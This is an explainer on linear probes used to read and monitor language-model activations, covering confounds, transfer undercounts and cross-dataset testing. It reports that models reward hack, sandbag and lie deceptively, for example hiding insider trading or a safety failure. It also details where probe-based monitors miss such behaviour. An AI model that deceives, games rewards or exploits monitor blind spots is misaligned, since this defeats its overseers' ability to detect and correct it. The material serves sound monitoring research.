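# Probes built from one kind of input, and the features they miss

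## How a probe is built around a chosen input

A probe is a small classifier that predicts, from the numbers inside a neural network, whether a given concept is present. The concept might be "this word is a noun" or "this user wants help with a cyberattack". Training changes only the probe, not the network. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes first became popular in 2016–2019, when researchers used them to catalogue what language models encode about grammar and meaning. Companies now also use probes as monitors, because the network computes its internal numbers anyway and reading them takes little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch misuse.

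A probe learns from examples that its builder supplies, and examples of an abstract concept always come in some particular form. For a deception probe, the builder might collect stories about liars, exam questions that the model is instructed to answer falsely, or role-play in which the model acts as a con man. That form is the probe's cue. Many of the inputs the finished probe is later used on evoke the concept in some other way, and the standard method of building a probe doesn't guarantee that it will respond to them.

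### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector, usually some thousands of numbers long, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer most probes read from the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. For layer ℓ and input x, Barez and colleagues write it as

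h_ℓ(x) = h₀(x) + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), with k running from 1 to ℓ.

Here h₀ is the vector for the input tokens. Attnₖ is the output of layer k's attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLPₖ is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. A probe at layer 20 therefore reads the sum of what the first 20 layers wrote and nothing from later layers.

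Most probes also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, a guess that a network encodes a concept as a direction φ in activation space. The projection φ · h(x), which is how far the activation lies along that direction, then roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeats the classic example from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, h(x) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ(x) φᵢ. The weaker version covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weaker version and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They also caution that a direction found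 for a concept may be only one of several places where the network represents it. If every concept had exactly one direction, the choice of cue would matter much less, because any clean set of examples should lead to that direction.

### The recipe

A harmless example shows all the steps. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, wanted to know whether language models encode grammaticality as something separate from how probable a sentence is. They had to name that concept before they started, as every probe-builder must. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of features without labels, avoid this step.)

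For the cue, the team needed ungrammatical sentences. Existing collections of sentences with human grammaticality judgements are small, and the team wanted to save them for testing, so they made their own. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and old books and damaged each one by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five, or shuffling a run of five. For example, "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his , Nelly?". In the probe's training, "ungrammatical" therefore meant "damaged in one of these three ways". The damaged sentences look nothing like people's actual mistakes, such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table".

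The positive and negative examples should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, because the probe can learn any other difference (a confound) instead. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, from a university course on interpretability, gives the example of a probe for mentions of France that may end up detecting Paris because most of its examples also mention Paris. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge 5,000 of their pairs, and it judged 93.72% of the damaged sentences ungrammatical. This checks the labels but does not separate broken grammar from the nonsense that random insertion also produces.

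Synthetic examples can introduce their own confounds. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained spam probes on a few real spam emails and had a language model write more. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC (the chance that a probe scores a random positive above a random negative) by 0.026 on average. Using ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes had begun to fit the language model's writing style.

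The next step is to choose which token and layer the probe reads. Wang and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, fitted a probe at every layer, and kept the layer that did best on a held-out fifth of the synthetic data. This common practice selects the layer that best detects shuffled and mutilated sentences. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) likewise picks its layer using textbook-style medical questions and keeps it for questions in other registers.

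A builder can average over all tokens instead of using the last one, but this can fail badly when inputs are much longer than the training prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with mean pooling on short prompts. It missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests and 99.13% of requests inside very long prompts full of code, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes the signal from a few harmful ones. Attention probes use a weighted average instead and compute the weights from the activations. An attention probe trained only on short prompts still missed 87.88% of the long-context attacks, while one that also trained on long prompts missed 1.34%. A redesigned probe that keeps the highest score from any ten-token window missed 3.03% after training only on short prompts. A builder can therefore design a probe to depend less on the chosen kind of input, but only after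 learning where that dependence causes failures.

With layer and position settled, the builder runs the model over all the examples, saves the activations, and fits the probe. The simplest method needs no training at all. It takes the difference of the two means:

w = mean(positives) − mean(negatives), with score s(x) = w · h(x).

Suppose the linear picture from above is right, and an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Then the difference of means works out to

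w = Σᵢ (ᾱᵢ⁺ − ᾱᵢ⁻) φᵢ,

where ᾱᵢ⁺ and ᾱᵢ⁻ are the average strengths of feature i in the positive and the negative examples. Two things follow. Every feature whose average differs between the two piles gets into w, whether or not it has anything to do with the concept. And a feature that does not differ between them drops out, even if it carries the very same concept in other inputs. A network might have one feature for scrambled word order and another for failed subject–verb agreement. A training set of scrambled sentences would give the second almost no weight.

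The other common method is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability, pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖².

The label yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The first part of the loss is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The second part penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of a few examples. Wang and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength α on the same synthetic data they used to choose the layer.

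The difference of means uses only the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression uses every example to find the direction that separates them best (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). The resulting directions can differ substantially. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of probe for rhetorical questions on Twitter. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 and the difference of means about 0.8, yet the cosine similarity of the two directions was mostly below 0.7, where 1 would mean the same direction. The method that separates the source inputs better may not do better on other inputs. In the medical study, the two methods scored about the same in most registers, but in the one labelled "note" the difference of means scored higher on all four models, by 0.070 AUROC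 on average.

### Scores, thresholds and the held-out test

A probe outputs a score, and AUROC measures how well the scores rank. With s⁺ the score of a random positive example and s⁻ that of a random negative one,

AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻).

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The measure needs no cut-off, which makes it convenient for research. But a monitor must either raise an alarm or not, so its builder sets a threshold τ, and the monitor flags every input that scores above it. Kramár and colleagues set τ by minimising a weighted error on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

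A high AUROC is weak evidence that a probe will perform well at the threshold τ, as Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A probe for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only half of the positives at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%. Part of that loss came from a cautious threshold, which Gao had only 69 negative cases to set and which only about 1% of negatives exceeded in the test. But a second probe, which predicts whether an AI agent will carry out a malicious instruction planted in its data, had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught none of 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. Such gaps are possible because AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and negative examples, while performance at a strict threshold depends only on the few highest-scoring negatives and how many positives score above them.

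The last step is to test the probe on examples held out from the fitting. This test can detect a probe that has memorised its training set, but not one that has learned the cue, because the held-out examples carry the same cue. If Paris accompanies France throughout the collection, the Paris detector passes. The test also cannot reveal a feature that dropped out of w, because neither the training examples nor the held-out ones include the inputs that would activate it.

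In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes on five models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from two standard collections. He used another 100 of each to pick the layer and to set a threshold that would catch about 95% of harmful requests. On a broad test with new harmful requests from the same collection, AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999. On 70 pairs of requests with matching topics, one harmful and one legitimate in each pair, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With its threshold unchanged, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B wrongly blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, fitted on the same activations, blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. A plausible explanation is that the harmful and harmless source requests also differed in subject matter, and that the probes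 had learned a good deal of this difference, which the broad test could not reveal.

Source and target do not always diverge like this. Although its training data was crude, the grammaticality probe beat the models' own sentence probabilities on English benchmarks of human judgements, and in most comparisons in six other languages. Wang and colleagues learned this from the benchmarks, because the probe's results on their held-out synthetic sentences would have been just as good if it had done poorly on human judgements.

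### Control tasks

Researchers had worried earlier that a probe might learn the task itself, even if the activations contained nothing of interest. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model from the generation before transformers, for parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and keeping that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have encoded these arbitrary assignments, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity.

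| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the nonlinear one could have reached most of its score by memorization, which is a large part of why linear probes became the default. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They also found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), which suggests that choosing a layer by accuracy can mean choosing the one where word identity is easiest to read.

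*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task gives it the same label every time, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. Later work has adapted the controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning the activation comes, so one control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat that control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

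That last control addresses position, a confound its designers already knew about. Hewitt and Liang's original control addresses only memorisation. A probe that detects Paris would pass it easily, because the activations do contain information about Paris.

### A monitor built from synthetic code

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the recipe to reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns its training reward by a shortcut, such as copying a stored answer or exploiting a flaw in the grader, without doing the task. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three leading open models and three benchmarks for AI agents. Its researchers computed a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples and used the resulting direction to monitor agents at work, whose transcripts can run to millions of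 tokens.

To find out what the direction stood for, Goodfire looked at the passages of internet text that scored highest on it. They were about computers built to do well on speed tests and a program that cheated by hiding information. This is decent evidence that a high score means something like gaming a measure, but it doesn't show what low scores mean, and any hack the probe misses would have a low score. Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks missed by a language model reading the agent's written reasoning. How much the probes still miss matters because the company hopes to use such monitors on every training run, where an unflagged hack can still earn its reward and teach the model to do it again.

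## What it means for a probe to miss a feature

A probe misses a feature when that feature carries the concept on some inputs and the probe's score barely responds to it. The linear picture makes this exact. Call the inputs that went into building a probe its source inputs, and the different ones it later runs on its target inputs. Let Δᵢ be the average strength of feature i in target inputs with the concept, minus its average strength in target inputs without it. The average scores of the two groups then differ by

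w · (mean(target positives) − mean(target negatives)) = Σᵢ Δᵢ (w · φᵢ).

The probe misses feature i if Δᵢ is large while w · φᵢ is close to zero. If Δᵢ is also small, the feature doesn't help tell the two groups apart, so leaving it out doesn't make the probe worse.

A false alarm is the reverse error, in which w has weight on something other than the concept and an input without the concept gets a high score. Both errors lower AUROC, so a builder has to look at positives and negatives separately to tell which one a probe makes. Missing a feature also differs from missing an example. If a spam email contains two signs of spam, a probe that detects only one of them will still flag it, but the probe will miss emails that contain only the other sign.

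### Four causes of the same low score

Suppose someone builds a deception probe from stories about liars, and it scores near chance on role-play. The probe may have learned a confound. For example, the dishonest stories may have contained more dialogue, so that w points towards dialogue. Or the probe may have learned a real feature of deception that only stories activate, such as one for a character lying to another character. Role-play might activate a different feature, one for the model's own false statements, which w doesn't capture because the stories didn't activate it.

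Third, the network may hold several copies of the same information. While the copies vary together, a probe can score well by reading any of them, and nothing in the source inputs favours the copy that will still be active on other inputs. Comparing probe directions is a risky way to count the copies. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction along which a network represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it out, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1.

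Finally, the network may encode the concept in a form that no linear probe can detect, whatever data the probe is trained on. These causes can occur together, but each produces a different sign.

| Cause | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Confound | False alarms on inputs that share the confound but lack the concept |
| Feature tied to the cue | Good scores on source inputs even after matching the confounds, and little response on target inputs |
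| One of several copies | Separate sets of directions that each give a working probe on the source inputs |
| Nonlinear encoding | A linear probe fails even when trained on the target inputs, and a nonlinear one succeeds |

### A toy model

A network with four coordinates can illustrate three of these causes. Coordinate g is active whenever the concept is present. Coordinate a is active only when the concept appears under cue A (say, stories), and b only when it appears under cue B (say, role-play). Coordinate s records surface format and is unrelated to the concept. In the order (g, a, b, s), positive examples average (1, 2, 0, 3) under cue A and (1, 0, 2, 0) under cue B. Negative examples average zero on every coordinate under both cues. Each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

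If we divide a probe's score by the length of w, the noise in the score is 1 as well, and the distance d between the two average scores decides everything. The score of a random positive minus that of a random negative has mean d and variance 2, so the chance that it is above zero is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the general version, for groups with unequal noise.

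A difference-of-means probe built from cue A has w = (1, 2, 0, 3), with length √14 ≈ 3.74. On cue A, the separation is 14/3.74 = 3.74 and the AUROC is Φ(2.65) = 0.996. On cue B, only g contributes, so w · (1, 0, 2, 0) = 1. The separation is then 1/3.74 = 0.27, and the AUROC is 0.575.

If the builder notices the format problem and matches the format across positives and negatives, both have the same s. The difference of means then becomes (1, 2, 0, 0), with length √5 ≈ 2.24. On cue A the AUROC is Φ(2.24/√2) = 0.943. On cue B the separation is 1/2.24 = 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.624. The table adds three more probes. One is trained on equal amounts of both cues, one reads g alone, and one is trained on cue B itself. The last is called the ceiling probe because it shows how much a linear probe could read on the target inputs. For the final column, each probe's threshold is set so that 5% of the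 cue-B negatives exceed it.

| Probe | Weights (g, a, b, s) | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | Cue-B positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A, format unmatched | (1, 2, 0, 3) | 0.996 | 0.575 | 8% |
| Cue A, format matched | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 0.943 | 0.624 | 12% |
| Both cues, format matched | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.890 | 0.890 | 53% |
| g alone | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.760 | 0.760 | 26% |
| Ceiling probe on cue B | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 0.624 | 0.943 | 72% |

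Matching the format removes the excess false alarms. On inputs that lack the concept but have the format of the cue-A positives (s = 3), the unmatched probe gives an average score of 2.41, far above the 0.27 it gives a real cue-B positive, and it flags 78% of them at the 5% threshold. The matched probe has no weight on s and flags 5%. But it still falls 0.319 short of the ceiling on cue B, compared with 0.368 for the unmatched probe, so matching closes only 13% of the gap. The rest comes from b, which was zero apart from noise in every training example. A builder who sees the false alarms drop could easily, and wrongly, conclude that the probe now detects the concept in general.

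Better fitting wouldn't help either. With equal noise in every coordinate, (1, 2, 0, 0) is the best linear probe for cue A, and logistic regression with plenty of data would give the same direction. On cue A, g and a carry the same information, and a is the stronger signal. The probe that reads g alone does better on cue B (0.760 against 0.624) but worse on cue A (0.760 against 0.943), so nobody who tunes on cue A would choose it. Training on both cues closes most of the gap but lowers the score on cue A by about 0.05, because the weight on b adds noise there but no signal.

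Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a general rule for losses of this kind. Let u be the difference of means in the target context, σ the noise in the probe's score there, and α the cosine between u and the difference of means in the source context. If the scores are roughly Gaussian and the cut-off sits midway between the two target classes, the error rate of the transferred probe is about

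Φ(−‖u‖α / 2σ).

In the toy model with matched formats, α is the cosine between (1, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0), which is 0.2. The probe's separation on cue B is therefore 0.45, compared with 2.24 for the ceiling probe, and its error rate is 41%. The size of the miss depends on how strong the shared feature is relative to the features tied to a cue. If g had strength 2 and a and b had strength 1, α would be 0.8 and the AUROC on cue B would be 0.897, only 0.046 below the ceiling.

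Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes the plain cosine a poorer guide. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on one dataset and tested them on another, for many pairs of datasets. The plain cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC. Weighting each direction in the cosine by how much the test activations vary along it raised this to 98%.

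### The undercount

The undercount of a source-built probe is the AUROC of the ceiling probe minus the AUROC of the source-built probe, both measured on the same target inputs. In the toy model, the matched probe's undercount is 0.943 − 0.624 = 0.319.

Undercounts this large occur in real models. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) built a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B from role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Two concern insider trading that the model may conceal, and the third concerns sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

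| Target inputs | Source-built probe | Ceiling probe | Undercount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 0.230 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 | 0.076 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.263 |

Yoo and Skapars also found a counterpart to the probe that reads g alone. They split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for small sets that transfer well. Probes trained only on role-play but restricted to about 15 components gained 0.22 on Insider Trading Report and 0.23 on Sandbagging, so the role-play data could have produced a much better probe. However, they needed labelled target examples to choose the components, and choosing the ones that the role-play probe weighted most heavily instead gave no real improvement.

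The undercount is a single number that doesn't identify the cause of the loss. In the toy model it is 0.368 with the confound and 0.319 without, and neither figure isolates how much of the loss is due to b. Like any figure based on AUROC, it also doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold, where the matched probe catches 12% of the positives and the ceiling probe catches 72%.

A ceiling probe is an ordinary probe, so it can learn a confound in the target inputs, which makes the undercount too large. With few labelled target examples, it may fit badly, which makes the undercount too small. If it is linear, neither it nor the source-built probe can read a nonlinear encoding. Both then score about 0.5, and the undercount is about zero even though the source-built probe has missed the feature completely. A high ceiling also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

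### Concepts that a linear probe cannot read

A small text classifier, made as an exercise for people learning interpretability, predicts eight yes-or-no properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food or a country, with over 95% accuracy on each. Linear probes on one of its 64-dimensional hidden layers detected seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but the linear probe for "country" scored only 0.487. A small neural network trained on the same activations scored 0.987 for "country", so the layer contained the information that the linear probe missed.

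The classifier had encoded two properties along one direction. Let t be the projection of an activation onto the food direction. It is positive if the text mentions food and negative if it doesn't. Its magnitude is close to zero if the text mentions a country and large if it doesn't, so t² alone predicts country with an AUROC of 0.976. A linear probe along this direction has to fail on country, because texts that mention a country lie in the middle, with about half of the other texts above them and half below. The two properties are statistically independent in the data, so neither is a proxy for the other.

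Larger networks have nonlinear encodings too. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes networks that mark a token's position in a sequence by the length of a vector. The positions form onion-like layers, so every direction cuts through several of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list many other nonlinear encodings, including circles for the days of the week and spirals for numbers used in addition. A linear probe can still detect some features in a curved encoding. For example, a straight line can separate any single day, or any run of neighbouring days, from the rest of the circle, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the days between them.

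Sometimes a linear probe misses a feature that it would have found if its builder had defined the concept slightly differently. The survey describes a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a white or a black stone reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A stone's colour is determined by whose stone it is and whose turn it is, but the combination is an exclusive-or, which no linear probe can compute from those two features.

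Linear probes can fail even on a network that stores every concept as a direction, if it stores more concepts than it has dimensions. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as only a few concepts are active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovering the concepts may then take a nonlinear method. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, the paper estimates that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer has about 4,096. Both estimates set unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so only their rough scale is meaningful. A linear probe can be perfect on the combinations of concepts in its training data and fail on new ones, and judging by the probe's accuracy alone, this looks the same as a failure caused by a feature being tied to a cue.

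The obvious remedy is a more flexible probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures what flexibility adds with a "probe gap", the accuracy of a small neural network minus that of a linear readout at the same layer. The corresponding gap in AUROC for "country" is 0.500. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proposes a smaller increase in flexibility, using probes that can also multiply pairs of projections and so read a quantity like t². These probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points on a task that depends on agreement between two tokens, across several sizes of the Pythia language model.

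Success is harder to interpret when the probe is more flexible, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a small neural network trained to name an object's colour had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time across six models. It scored 88% to 99% on the control task, so its success with real colours was not evidence that the models encoded them.

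### "Not found" and "not encoded"

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, built from these inputs, did not find the concept at this layer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the failure of every attempted probe is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The strength of that evidence must depend on how varied the attempts were, so ten linear probes built from ten sets of stories count as little more than one attempt.

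*Steerable but Not Decodable* shows that whether an answer can be decoded from a model's activations depends on the reader. In 61 of 72 combinations of a model and a task, the simplest reader, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate activation, could decode the answer. One more needed a slightly adjusted version, and five needed a small neural network. In the last five, every reader failed, but adding a task-specific vector to the activations still pushed the model towards doing the task.

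The choice of inputs matters at least as much. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes built from a single kind of statement scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each of them, including sycophantic lies, so the model did have a general direction for truth that the single-source probes had missed.

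A probe's success also needs careful interpretation, even if it is a ceiling probe. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed pairs of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Trained and untrained networks differed clearly only when the team instead predicted the activations from the numbers. The two numbers explained nearly all the variation in the activations of a network trained with strong weight decay, but only about a fifth in the wide untrained networks. A high ceiling therefore shows that a linear readout exists on the target inputs. A researcher can fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network to find out how much of that readout was learned.

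## Testing a probe on inputs it was not built from

Measuring an undercount requires two kinds of input, one to build the probe from and one to test it on. Cross-input validation extends this to every kind of input the builder can list. For deception, the list might include stories, role-play, exam questions the model deliberately answers wrong, and reports in which an AI agent hides what it did. The builder collects a dataset of positive and negative examples for each kind, trains a probe on each dataset, and tests every probe on every dataset. The scores form a transfer matrix, where row i, column j holds the score of the probe trained on dataset i and tested on dataset j.

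The diagonal entries are the scores of the ceiling probes, which are trained and tested on the same kind of example. Subtracting any other entry from the diagonal entry in its column gives an undercount.

### A small transfer matrix

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, filled in a matrix with two kinds of deception by Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed kind, the prompt states a fact and tells the model to answer questions about it deceptively. In the spontaneous kind, the prompt gives the model a motive to deceive but no instruction to do so. For example, the model compiles a factory's safety log, a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting the failure will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. A second language model classified the spontaneous answers as honest or deceptive.

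| Probe built from | AUROC on instructed | AUROC on spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The probe built from spontaneous deception has an undercount of 0.001 on instructed deception, while the probe built from instructed deception has an undercount of 0.063 on spontaneous deception. This is a problem for anyone who builds a monitor from instructed lies, which are much easier to collect. The 0.918 also slightly overstates performance, because it comes from the combination of token positions that worked best on the spontaneous data.

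The gap was far larger when Luikham trained probes to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. The probe built from instructed answers correctly classified 99.5% of honest spontaneous answers but only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions. The ceiling probe correctly classified 92.5% of the fabrications and 77.1% of the omissions, so the information needed to identify them was present.

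Without a ceiling probe, a low score could mean that the source-built probe missed a feature or that there was nothing to find. In Luikham's results, even a probe trained on spontaneous examples had an AUROC of only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. A source-built probe that scored 0.6 there would have missed almost nothing that a linear probe could detect. On the tokens of the answer, the same score would be 0.38 below the ceiling probe's.

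Luikham also reports "retention", the accuracy of the transferred probe divided by that of the ceiling probe. For the instructed probe on spontaneous answers, retention is 0.893/0.934, or 96%. But guessing, which has an accuracy of 0.5, would have a retention of 54%. If we count only accuracy above chance, the probe's retention is 91%.

### Deception probes built from role-play

The results for the role-play probe that Yoo and Skapars built for Llama 3.1 8B form one row of a larger matrix. The probe's undercounts ranged from 0.076 on Insider Trading Confirm to 0.263 on sandbagging. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit in a report that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this, and a user asks it to confirm that it didn't use inside information. In the sandbagging set, the model is prompted to do badly on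 some tasks and behave normally on others.

GPT-4o labelled the answers as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones. This left 231 role-play answers, of which only 59 were honest. They averaged the layer-15 activations over each answer before computing the 100 principal components of the role-play data. The ceiling probes were trained on target examples but could use only these 100 components. Their high scores therefore show that the main directions of variation in the role-play data already contain what a probe needs on the other three datasets. The role-play probe had simply put its weights in the wrong places. (A ceiling probe with access to the full activations might score higher still, so the true undercounts could be larger.)

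To find better components, Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search. It starts with no components. At each step it tries adding each of the 100, trains a probe on role-play using only the components chosen so far plus the new one, and measures AUROC on labelled target examples. It keeps the component that raises AUROC most and stops when none raises it by more than 0.001. On average it stopped at 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for sandbagging. The resulting probes scored 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the ceilings.

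Yoo and Skapars call this an upper bound on transfer. The weights come only from role-play, but the search uses target labels to choose which components get a weight, and a builder who had those labels could train the ceiling probe directly. Scoring the probe on target examples that the search hadn't used prevents it from fitting individual answers, but the choice of components still suits that particular dataset. A greedy search can also miss components that help only in combination, so the result isn't a strict mathematical maximum.

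Choosing components without target labels, by taking the same number in order of variance, worked as well as the search only on Confirm, where the ordinary probe was already good. Even target labels don't help if the builder uses them naively. When Yoo and Skapars picked the components that a target-trained probe weighted most and then fitted a new probe to them on role-play, that probe scored below chance on sandbagging. This could happen if some components separate the classes well in both datasets but in opposite directions.

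Yoo and Skapars' most successful method used the language model GPT-5-mini as a judge. For each component, the model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component got more than 6. They trained a probe on the 19 components that got a 6 in both of two runs.

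| Target inputs | Ordinary role-play probe | Judge's 19 components | Greedy search | Ceiling probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The judge closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on Report, and 25% on sandbagging. Measured against the ceiling, the figures are 76% and 21%. A probe trained on the other 81 components did worse on all three targets, so the judge's ratings did help identify useful components. One component it rated highly contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which is a plausible sign of lying in many settings. But for two of the three targets, the greedy search also chose a component that contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status, which the judge had rated 3. Either the judge overlooked that component's relevance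 or the search exploited a coincidence, and only an intervention on the component could show which.

These results come from one model and one source dataset. Yoo and Skapars probed layer 15 because earlier work had found that truth probes transfer best there, so even their "source-only" methods used some knowledge of transfer.

### Holding out a whole dataset

A builder with a dozen datasets wouldn't deploy a probe trained on just one of them. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, estimates how a probe trained on the whole collection would handle the next unfamiliar dataset. For datasets D₁ to D_K,

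LODOᵢ = score on Dᵢ of a probe trained on every dataset except Dᵢ.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation to test probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Some datasets contain direct requests for harmful material, others attacks hidden in emails or tool outputs, and others ordinary questions. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under the usual cross-validation, which mixes every dataset into both training and test, and 0.912 under LODO. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

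Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by identifying the dataset. A classifier trained on the same activations identified the source dataset correctly 89.1% of the time.

The average also hides how much the miss rate varies between datasets. With its threshold at 0.5, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a held-out set of instructions planted in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the plain harmful requests in HarmBench. On Qwen 3.5 2B, the corresponding probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A transfer matrix therefore describes only one model, and a builder who switches models has to measure it again.

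A probe can score low on a held-out dataset because the dataset is hard even for a probe trained on it. The probe's held-out accuracy was 77.7% on a dataset called deepset and 77.8% on one called qualifire. When the training data included prompts from the same sources, accuracy was 80.2% on deepset and 95.8% on qualifire. Leaving deepset out of training lowered accuracy on it by only 2.5 points, so deepset may just be hard or badly labelled. The drop for qualifire was 18 points, so it contains a good deal that the probe didn't learn from the other datasets. The comparison is rough, since deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts and the two accuracies come from different samples.

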